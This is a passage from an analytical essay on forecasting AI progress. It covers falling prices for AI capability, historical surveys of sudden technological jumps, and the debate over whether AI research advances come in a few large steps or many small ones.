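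The measured fall in prices also depends on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the models that offered the best value, and when they included every model, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. Zhu gave each listing equal weight whether or not anyone bought it. For 56 models with records of use in 2025, a version of his index fell about 7-fold in a year, and about 21-fold when he gave more weight to the most-used models. The margins of error are wide and the records come from one marketplace, but these figures are much closer to the other studies than to his headline figure. In his data, the price of the cheapest model above a given level of capability fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, so the choice of models can't explain the whole gap between his results and the other studies.

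A last difficulty is that benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, which raises its score without any gain in ability and makes the price of a given ability appear to fall. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor his scale. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but reduced the estimated annual fall in price from about 40 per cent to 29 per cent with his main method, and from 59 per cent to 32 per cent with another. The studies that fix a score on one benchmark could have the same problem.

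Prices can fall because of competition as well as better technology. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of competition by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone may run and which therefore leave little room for profit. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found an improvement of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. By that estimate, the decline due to advances in AI itself is well below the headline rates, though still faster than the fall in DNA sequencing costs.

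While a fixed AI capability gets cheaper, the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as developers made them larger and let them reason for longer. No product in the older studies behaved quite like this. A watt of solar capacity, for example, is the same unit every year. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a particular job for less than a person's wage should use the falling cost of a fixed capability. That trend applies only once some model can do the job, and it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

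### How much margin an AI trend needs

The comparison with older technologies makes AI look better in one respect, because it sets one to three years of AI data against averages over a decade or more. DNA sequencing costs were so volatile (K was 0.83) that in a year only one standard deviation better than average they would have fallen more than fivefold, as much as the lower of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for AI. Costs may also fall fastest when a technology is young. Solar panel costs fell by about 10 per cent a year after 1980, but the total fall since 1956 implies a rate of about 17 per cent a year before that. Most cost records begin once a product is selling in quantity, so they miss this early stage, which makes up nearly all of the AI record.

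Farmer and Lafond's method can't yet give a proper margin of error for forecasts of AI prices. Their formula requires more than three yearly changes, and Gundlach and colleagues had only 19 months of data. A forecaster could use monthly changes instead, but this adds less information than it seems to. With 18 monthly changes and a forecast 60 months ahead, the term for future shocks is 60, and the term for misjudging the underlying rate is 60²/18, or 200. More than three-quarters of the expected squared error would then come from misjudging that rate, even if every month's shock were independent.

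Zhu's monthly figures suggest that the shocks are not small and regular either. Prices of existing models hardly moved. Nearly all of the decline came in months when new models appeared, and half of it came in February and September 2025. The new models in those two months included DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

His index also allows a small test of extrapolation. Its logarithm fell by 0.81 over the eleven months to December 2025. If that trend had continued, it would have fallen by about another 0.52 by July 2026, a 40 per cent drop in the index, but it rose by 0.05. The margins of error are wide enough that the slower end of the estimates for 2025 is compatible with what followed, so prices may have stopped falling or only paused between important releases.

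## Counting sudden jumps in past technologies

Average rates of falling cost hide the size of individual steps, and anyone worried about AI arriving with little warning needs to know how big the largest step is likely to be. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps.

### Measuring a jump in years

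To compare jumps in technologies as different as ships and explosives, the researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In their example, a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new version now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the new version arrived 95 years early.

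A discontinuity is an advance that would have taken at least ten years at the previous rate of progress. Discontinuities of 10 to 100 years are moderate, and those of more than 100 years are large. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span grew from 176 metres to 564, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken about 130 years at the old rate.

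Measuring a jump requires an estimate of the earlier rate of progress. For each record, the researchers chose whether to fit a straight line or an exponential curve, and whether to split the history into periods. If a record was short or noisy, a point well above the fitted trend might mean very little, so they also judged whether each jump fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and called it robust if it did.

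The Eiffel Tower shows why the survey needed this second test. The tallest Egyptian pyramid stood 146.5 metres high, and for more than four thousand years nobody built anything over 20 per cent taller. The trend was so flat that the tower, finished in 1889, counts as a jump of about 10,000 years. This is the largest figure in the survey, but the tower isn't among the large robust jumps.

### What the survey found

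*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity, and 12 (32 per cent) had one that was both large and robust. Only ten events produced all of the large, robust discontinuities, and the paper describes each of them.

| Event | Date | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
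| SS *Great Eastern* | 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 (military payload) |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
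| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of crossing (military payload) | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

The 12 trends overlap a good deal. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of them, because three of the survey's height records were identical at that date. The *Great Eastern* accounts for two, one for each way of measuring its size. Four of the ten events were faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic. If we count areas instead of trends, nine out of 21 (43 per cent) had a large robust jump. The headline percentage depends on how finely the researchers divided up their subject.

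Large robust jumps supplied an average of 14 per cent of the progress in a trend, or 38 per cent in the trends that had any. The rest came from ordinary improvements, moderate jumps and jumps in records too unclear to judge. The average trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She expected the data to contain many small errors but would have been surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events.

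### Four cases

Nuclear weapons are the most frequently cited example. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective. On these rough figures, effectiveness had been doubling every 500 years, and the bomb added eleven doublings at once, or 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years. Assuming linear growth instead of doubling, the same rough figures give three million years. The jump in energy per weight is enormous on either assumption. AI Impacts found no clear improvement over conventional explosives in energy per dollar, though it considered that evidence weak.

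Grace lists several things that may have made the bomb so abrupt. It used a source of energy that was new to engineers, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. Timing also mattered, because even physicists mostly thought such weapons impossible until a few years before the first ones, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that by the time anyone discovered the possibility, the weapons were already worth building at great expense. Engineers had no earlier decades in which they could have built small, poor ones. By contrast, people have worked on AI since the 1950s and have sold weak versions of it for years, though a new AI method could still be discovered as late as fission was.

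Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so its *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. It puts the ship about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a particular date, here the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size. No ship built then could have been much earlier, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size soon afterwards.

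In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere checked the case separately using the ship's length of 211 metres, and estimated that it was about 40 years ahead of its time. Estimates for the same ship range from 11 to 400 years, depending on the curve and the metric. Fitting the wrong curve may also explain some of the survey's other jumps. Ten of its trends did not stay linear or exponential throughout, and all ten had discontinuities, while trends that kept to one shape were about half as likely to have any.

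The ship never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years, so neither the exponential nor the hyperbolic curve would have helped a forecaster much in 1860.

Neither of the survey's two AI cases had a jump of ten years. In 2012, AlexNet competed in ImageNet, an annual contest for programs that label pictures. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team got at least 25 per cent of the images wrong in 2010 and 2011, and that AlexNet got 16.4 per cent wrong. This put it only a few years ahead of the trend, but two years of earlier scores are barely enough to establish a trend. The evidence from chess is much better. Swedish testers rated the best programs from 1984 to 2018, and the most noticeable departure, in about 2007, put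 programs four or five years ahead of the trend.

### A sample with fewer hand-picked jumps

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, including some suggested by members of the public, to whom it had offered a bounty. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, not as an estimate. However, the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it, which would bias the figures downward.

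In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to estimate a base rate for sudden jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, which was presumably compiled without jumps in mind, and judged whether each one's progress had been discontinuous, relying mostly on its Wikipedia entry. He decided that 19 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big (24 per cent of the sample), including those in printing, aviation and wartime radar.

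This is close to AI Impacts' 32 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. AI Impacts needed numerical data and excluded the first appearance of anything, because going from no scooters to one would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters. Sempere did not need numerical data, and he counted the Wright brothers' first flight as a jump. He admitted that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. His sample also shares some of the bias in the cost data, since most technologies with a history on Wikipedia are ones that somebody managed to build.

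To make the figures comparable, Sempere assumed that a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, robust jump. That leaves 4 technologies out of 50, which he rounded up to about 10 per cent. A commenter who had apparently worked on the AI Impacts survey replied that its 32 per cent applies only to trends that had already passed a preliminary check. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, or three out of seven if one that Sempere himself had marked as doubtful is left out. Applying that last fraction to his 12 gives about 5 technologies out of 50, which hardly changes the answer. Sempere responded that eight cases were too few to tell the two fractions apart.

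He also estimated that, leaving out printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after a technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. He took this to mean a chance of about 1 per cent a year for technologies that ever have a large robust jump, and 0.1 per cent a year for technologies in general. The second figure matches AI Impacts' average of one jump per thousand years, but this is weak confirmation because he had taken the one-third figure from AI Impacts' results.

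For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust jump at some point to 30 per cent, and the yearly chance to 2 per cent if AI is a technology that will have such a jump. He based these figures on his experience as a forecaster and did not claim a principled method. Over ten years, his general figures give a 1 per cent chance of a jump, and his AI figures give between 5 and 6 per cent. He added that the estimates might apply only while people do the research.

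### A default for AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the position that jumps are rare and examines whether any argument shows that AI is an exception. It concludes that none does, but describes the question as open.

One argument for expecting a sudden jump in AI is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, and whoever finds it will make a huge advance at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented plenty of simple things, yet jumps have been rare. Another argument is that a developer who has built one human-level system can quickly run a great many copies. All software can be copied this way, but a new audio player doesn't cause a jump, because it replaces a slightly worse one that was already on everybody's computer. Copying is therefore unlikely to create a jump, though it could make an existing one more important.

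A third argument concerns uneven skills. A machine can't fully replace a person until it can do every part of the job, and by then it will probably be far better than a person at some parts. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be superhuman at noticing cyclists. AI Impacts answers that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, and that people can usually start using a machine for the parts it does well before it can do the rest, as drivers have done for years with computer navigation.

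The argument in nearly all of these replies is that the supposed cause is common in other technologies and jumps are rare, so the cause can't often produce them. This is a good argument if jumps really are rare. But the group had verified around five discontinuities of ten years or more when it wrote the page, and the finished survey contains 63 events that caused one. Most of these are moderate or doubtful, and large robust jumps are still rare per year, so the default still holds. However, it deserves less confidence than the group gave it on the page, as Grace's own change of mind suggests.

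AI Impacts also said it would expect more discontinuities around the arrival of AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial one on a metric that people had worked on beforehand. It had not checked whether AlphaZero, a program that learned to play several board games, was a discontinuity in the ability to play many games with one system.

Measuring jumps in years makes them harder to find in AI than in most other fields. Before 1945, explosives improved by about 1.4 per cent every ten years, so a new explosive 15 per cent better would have been a hundred-year jump. Effective compute in AI grows 10.7-fold a year, so a developer would have to increase it about 20-billion-fold in one step to make a ten-year jump.

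A commenter on Sempere's post did a similar calculation for a government that had secretly spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate training runs were then growing, this ten-thousandfold increase would have put the project a little under four years ahead. The commenter took this as a reason to expect no discontinuity in AI, which is correct by the survey's definition. But the project would still surprise everyone if the government suddenly revealed it, so the conclusion is not very reassuring.

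### Which metric counts

Whether nuclear weapons count as a sudden jump depends on whether one divides their energy by weight or by cost. AI Impacts found more generally that the choice of measure matters when it sorted its 38 trends by what they measured. A feature is a quality that is good to have but isn't the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure is close to the main purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day.

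| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The further a metric is from what people want, the more often it seems to jump. This may be because people compete hardest to improve what they care about most, and so find the small steps, or because a rich enthusiast can transform a metric that nobody else is trying to improve, as Brunel did. The exact ratio means little, because the comparison rests on six performance trends and many of the product features are overlapping records for height or ocean crossings. Still, the comparison suggests that a jump in some narrow test of AI is much more likely than a jump in AI's overall economic value.

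A metric can also turn gradual progress into a jump if a technology has to pass a threshold before it counts. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have beaten the trend for ships by only six years. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919. By then, 16 years of improvement had made them about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record speed for crossing the Atlantic roughly quadrupled in one day.

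The size of the telegraph's jump depends on the length of the message. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. For the survey's 140-character message, this was still two thousand years' worth of progress over sending a ship, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Commenters on Sempere's post had the same disagreement about GPT-3, which he had called "maybe a discontinuity". It had ten times as many parameters as the largest model a few months earlier. One commenter replied that GPT-3 was almost a perfect example of continuous progress, since OpenAI had noticed that performance improved predictably with size and kept making models larger. By the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, GPT-3's progress does seem continuous. Another commenter agreed about GPT-3 but objected to judging a model by one measure. A model that is on trend at predicting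 text could still improve suddenly at writing code or reasoning, and a jump in any strategically important ability would matter.

A low rate of jumps in each metric doesn't imply a low rate for AI as a whole. If twenty abilities matter and the metric for each has a 1 per cent chance of a large robust jump in a decade, the chance of at least one jump is about 18 per cent, assuming independence. The abilities aren't independent, because the same models supply all of them, so the true figure could be much lower. AI Impacts responds that a new ability important enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in something broader that people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is plausible for a financial advantage but less convincing for a military or political one, which might not appear in any existing record until somebody had used it.

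### Precursors and hindsight

Historians can usually find an earlier, cruder version of any invention, and including it makes the jump smaller. While working on the survey, Korzekwa was often surprised to find that little-known advances just before a famous one had been rapid enough to shrink or eliminate the jump. Lasers, for example, followed explosive flashes that Manhattan Project scientists had developed 15 to 20 years earlier. He suggested that this happened because technology as a whole was speeding up from about 1700 to 1950, so almost anything invented then came after a period of record progress.

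In the same essay on major advances, he observed that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work, sometimes about fairly basic things, until somebody succeeded. Together, these two patterns mean that a history can look smooth on a chart even though people at the time, including the specialists, did not know what was coming.

One commenter on Sempere's post agreed with Korzekwa's LessWrong critic that hindsight can make anything look continuous. The commenter proposed asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other large groups of people and their decision-makers. The Aztecs, for example, did not see European ships grow gradually, though European shipbuilders may have. Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed over jumps in his cases like this. Engineers built several versions of radar during the Second World War, each a little better than the last, but he still counted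 radar as a jump because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective. If hindsight had led him to miss some jumps, his figure of 24 per cent would be too low.

The commenter is right that a precursor gives no warning to people who haven't heard of it or don't understand it. That is a reason to ask what somebody could have predicted at the time, which was sometimes a great deal. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Anyone who followed rocket progress in the 1950s could have worked out that the first rocket with enough range would be many times faster than any aircraft. They could not have predicted this from transatlantic speed records alone. For AI, this suggests watching methods that are still worse than the leading ones but improving faster.

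Korzekwa and his readers also debated why the first version of most inventions is poor but the first atomic bomb was not. A critic pointed out that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was crude, with hardly any moving parts, yet was far more powerful than any conventional bomb. The critic thought this showed that physics alone had determined the outcome. Korzekwa replied that the bomb contained about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its designers had a strong reason to avoid building a useless one first. The laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as great, but trial versions were cheap, and the first laser wasn't much use.

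His explanation fits both cases, though two cases can't establish it. Developers can train small AI models cheaply before they pay for large ones, so in this respect AI is more like the laser. Another reader suggested that AI might instead resemble ships and buildings, where setting a record only takes someone willing to pay for a bigger version of what already exists. Korzekwa agreed that building heights had hardly followed the limits of engineering, and that his patterns would be a poor guide if AI behaved the same way. He doubted that it would, because the AI abilities people worry about are far more valuable than height, but he then recalled that penicillin was valuable too and had gone largely unused for a decade.

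### Smooth progress can still be fast

AI could progress quickly without sudden jumps, though a forecast of continuous progress is easy to mistake for a forecast of slow progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that draws on arguments by Christiano, tries to separate the two. Christiano expects that before AI makes the world economy grow by 100 per cent a year, a weaker AI will make it grow by perhaps 50 per cent. He thinks the weaker AI will probably come years earlier, but progress would still count as continuous if the gap were much shorter, provided that AI passed through the stages in between.

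The essay applies this to research feedback. In the older picture of an intelligence explosion, AI contributes little to research until it reaches human level, then suddenly begins to improve itself. In the continuous picture, AI speeds up research slightly at first and then more and more, so progress is already accelerating before AI reaches human level. If the technical problem is equally hard in both pictures, human-level AI arrives sooner in the continuous one, so people might have less time, though they would get more warning signs.

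The survey includes an example of very fast progress without a jump. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles an hour each year before the first jet-powered cars, and by about 164 miles an hour each year afterwards. No single car was ten years ahead of a straight-line trend through all the records, because each new record followed the last so closely. A forecast of no discontinuity in land speed would have been correct by this measure, but it would not have indicated the ninetyfold increase in the rate.

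Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change came at the same time as a discontinuity. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The brightest artificial light got about half a per cent brighter each year until the 1940s, then an average of 90 per cent brighter each year for 65 years. If the association is real, people who see a jump in AI should expect faster progress to follow, not a return to the old rate. Grace described this as a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

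## Whether progress in every field comes in many small steps

In AI Impacts' survey, large robust jumps accounted for only about 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. Robin Hanson uses the term "lumpiness" for the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. He thinks that most progress in research generally comes from small advances, and that no single AI team is therefore likely to leap far ahead of the others.

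### Hanson's argument

Hanson made the argument in a 2018 blog post. He expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but across the world rather than inside one dominant system. The main reason he could see to expect a dominant system was that one team might find a very large advance that the others lacked. He therefore asked whether AI research is likely to produce more such advances than other research.

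Hanson starts from studies that find most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He uses citations to check whether some fields are exceptions, because a larger advance should attract more citations. Citation counts have nearly the same distribution in most fields. He concludes that AI research probably depends no more on large advances than other fields do, so a team that makes a discovery will usually gain only a small lead.

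In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson says, for example, that the biggest jumps in the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 were a small fraction of the total improvement. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work, which spreads out its effect.

Lumpiness also affects how likely AI is to arrive early. Suppose the average forecast is 200 years. If AI depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance that it arrives next year is about half a per cent, the same as in any later year. If it depends on thousands of small advances, a few lucky ones make little difference, and the chance next year is close to zero. This is reassuring only if the forecaster knows roughly how much work remains. Hanson thought he knew, and estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away.

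### The shape of citation counts

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, compared 14 fields, from agricultural economics to nuclear physics. Papers published in 1999 had an average of about 39 citations in developmental biology but fewer than 6 in aerospace engineering. To remove this difference, they divided each paper's count, c, by the average for its field and year, c₀:

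c_f = c / c₀

Suppose field A has five papers with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 200 citations, and field B has five with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40. The averages are 50 and 10. Dividing each paper's citations by its field's average gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4 in both fields, so the two curves coincide. Dividing by the average doesn't guarantee this. If B's papers had 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 citations, the average would still be 10, but the results would range from 0.8 to 1.2.

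Real fields behaved much like A and B. The rescaled counts in all 14 fields roughly followed the same log-normal curve, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. On the fitted curve, the top 1 per cent of papers receive about 12 per cent of the citations and the top 10 per cent receive about 44 per cent. No paper in the data had more than about 5 per cent of the citations for its field and year.

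Whether this counts as "many small steps" is partly a matter of taste. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the word, asks whether such a distribution is already lumpy, and whether ordinary lumpiness might be enough for one team to leap ahead. The question is worth taking seriously because nuclear physics, which made the atomic bomb possible, follows much the same curve as the other fields, at least in papers since 1990.

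### How similar the fields are

In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) repeated the test on 184 fields. Across all fields, the most-cited tenth of papers had more than 2.36 times the average for their field. If citations were distributed the same way in every field, about 10 per cent of the papers in each would pass that mark. The actual share ranged from 7 per cent in crystallography to 14 per cent in research on paper and wood. It was below 9 or above 11 per cent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Fields with a high share in 1999 also tended to have had one in 1994, so the differences weren't just noise.

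Much of the disagreement comes from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. When Waltman and colleagues left them out too, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with about 14 expected by chance. A weaker version of Hanson's premise still holds. Most fields have similar citation curves, but citations are noticeably more unequal in some, especially in engineering and materials science.

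The fields also differed much more when Waltman and colleagues counted three years of citations instead of ten. This is a problem for Hanson's view that citations could reveal unusual lumpiness even if it had begun only in the previous five years. Many papers that recent have had three years or less to collect citations.

According to the review *Science of science* (2022), Radicchi and Castellano later made nearly all fields coincide by also raising the rescaled counts to a power, which they estimated from the data. But this can't support Hanson's argument, because raising counts to a power changes how unequal they are. Squaring, for example, turns 1, 2 and 4 into 1, 4 and 16. The adjustment can therefore make a lumpy field match a smooth one.

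### Whether citations measure the size of an advance

Dividing a paper's citations by its field's average removes any difference in how much two fields achieve. If every paper in field A achieved a hundred times as much as its counterpart in field B, the curves would still coincide. Citations can therefore suggest whether AI's biggest advances are large compared with its typical ones, but they can't show whether those advances are large compared with the distance left to human-level AI. The second comparison matters more for whether one team could leap ahead.

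Hanson himself pointed out another weakness, which is that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the three best advances are worth 3, 2 and 1 in one field, and 1,000, 10 and 1 in another. If researchers in both fields give 100 citations to the best, 50 to the second and 20 to the third, the citation counts will be identical. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness before believing it.

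The possibility deserves more weight than he gave it. Radicchi and colleagues mention that votes for candidates in proportional elections follow a very similar curve, even though votes don't measure the size of a discovery. The common shape may come from the way people divide their attention. Golosovsky (2020), in *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, traces it to the "fitness" of papers, meaning their appeal to readers, which has a similar distribution in physics, mathematics and economics. In his model, researchers also find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so a paper that already has citations tends to gain more. Neither a paper's appeal nor its existing citation count is the same as the size of the advance it reports.

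In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the size of some AI advances directly. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements to see how much computation each one saved. Most reduced it by less than a factor of two. The main exception was the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. They estimate that this change supplied 72 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023. No paper in Radicchi's data had close to that share of its field's citations, which suggests that citations can badly understate the largest advances.

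The 72 per cent figure is uncertain. An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), credited the transformer with only about 20 per cent of the gains, or nearly two years of progress. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the training run, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured savings of 8-fold to 29-fold and extrapolated to 352-fold at the scale of 2023, although their largest model had only 29 million parameters. When they varied the estimated growth of the advantage by 25 per cent, most of the gains still came from the transformer and one other large change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

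The transformer doesn't fit either side's view very well. It was one large advance, but its benefits arrived over several years as developers trained bigger models. Its inventors also published it, so other teams could use it.

### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated the lumpiness of AI progress on their shared blog about a decade before Hanson's post. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program learned the board game Go without studying any human games, and was superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky stressed that it was stronger and simpler than the previous version, with one neural network instead of two.

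Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be predicting that AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge about each subject and components from many specialised companies, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being nowhere near able to beat a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI, but he thought progress should have looked slower and more piecemeal if Hanson was right.

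Hanson replied that one big AI advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often advances of each size occur, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates for earthquakes. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that advances this large come at random, on average once in 20 years if AI is an ordinary field and once in 5 years if it is unusually lumpy. The chance of seeing exactly one in a decade is 30 per cent in the ordinary case and 27 per cent in the lumpy one, so a single advance is almost no evidence either way. The chance of seeing exactly two is 8 per cent in the ordinary case and 27 per cent in the lumpy one, which favours lumpiness by more than three to one.

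The earthquake comparison answers the argument about frequency but not the one about knowledge. If a program can discard everything people know about Go and improve, that is some evidence about other subjects, even from one case. Hanson's better reply is that Go is unusually easy to learn in this way. A program can play millions of games against itself, each with a definite winner, but it can't practise running a company like that. In the interview, Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, though one in line with the previous 70 years of computing, and said that experienced researchers could list the simplifying assumptions that made the problem easier.

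### Citations to machine learning since 2018

Hanson predicted that citations in recent machine learning would not be much lumpier than in most other fields. A proper test would compare machine learning papers alone with papers in other fields, after rescaling citation counts by year. None of the later studies described here does this, though their results count slightly against his prediction.

The closest study is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 7.2 million computer science papers. It measured inequality in citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper gets them all. The coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after the transformer appeared in 2017, then fell slightly. If citations follow a log-normal distribution,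 that rise would increase the share going to the top 1 per cent of papers from about 13 to 19 per cent.

But these figures cover all of computer science, and AI's share of its papers grew from 40 per cent to over 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025. A changing mix of subjects can raise the coefficient without any subject becoming lumpier. In the invented example, fields A and B each have a Gini coefficient of 0.64, but pooling their papers gives a coefficient of 0.73.

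Citations in computer science may have been more unequal than average even earlier. According to *The skewness of computer science* (2009), the top 7 per cent of articles collected more than half of the citations, whereas the curve fitted by Radicchi and colleagues implies about 37 per cent. The two studies may have counted different kinds of papers, which could explain some of the difference. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that about 20 per cent of AI papers receive 80 per cent of the citations. In every field it examined, the split was more unequal among AI papers than among other papers. But that study is about the use of AI across the sciences, not research to improve AI.

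Hanson also suggested looking at the value of patents, which would be more directly relevant, but these studies don't cover patents.

### From small advances to a leading team

Small advances can still produce a sudden result. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that many of the improvements behind the first atomic bomb did not increase its explosive yield on their own. The yield went from zero to about 22 kilotons once all the improvements were in place. *Lumpiness* describes how the same could happen in AI, with most insights barely improving a system until one more takes it past a threshold. Citations would not reveal this beforehand. AI systems have mostly become more useful a little at a time, which is evidence against such a threshold, but there could still be one at the point where they can do research without human help.

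A team could also get ahead by keeping its advances secret. Citation data cover only published work, and a company has most reason to hide the discoveries that would give it the longest lead, so the missing data are the most likely to contradict Hanson. A company might not even need a large discovery if it could keep enough small ones secret.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson considers another way one large system could come to dominate, which is by doing a wide range of tasks more efficiently than many specialised systems. He compares this worry to Marx's prediction that a monopolist would take over each industry, and says most scholars now don't expect even unregulated firms to become that large. The critics he quotes reply that in AI, one system trained to do a whole job has tended to beat one assembled from separate parts. If that continues, a single system could come to dominate even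 if every improvement to it is small.

Published advances don't help every team equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms made training about 3,360 times more efficient for a developer working at the scale of leading models, but only about 20 times more efficient for one using very little computation. When an advance works best at large scale, the teams that can afford the biggest training runs benefit most, even if another team discovered it.

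## How fast earlier general-purpose technologies spread

A better AI system changes the economy only when people use it, and earlier inventions often took decades to come into use. Forecasters who expect AI to spread as slowly usually compare it with general-purpose technologies. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) defines one as a technology that starts with much room for improvement and comes to have wide use, many applications and many spillover effects. Steam engines, electric motors and computers qualify. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare, but their uses are too narrow for them to count as a general-purpose technology.

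In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare two inventions to show why it matters whether a technology is general-purpose. Output per worker grew faster while workplaces were installing light bulbs, but growth returned to its old rate once they all had them. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, kept improving and led to further inventions, so its effect on growth lasted longer. They conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, resembles the dynamo.

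General-purpose technology is a loose category. Baily and colleagues' examples range from the domestication of plants to the internet. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, saw a similar list and doubted that history was long enough for so many separate revolutions. In practice, most comparisons are with electricity, which spread to nearly every industry and is well documented. The economic historian Paul David wrote in 1989 that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics", and economists of his own time had the same difficulty finding the effects of computers in the statistics.

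### Rebuilding the factory

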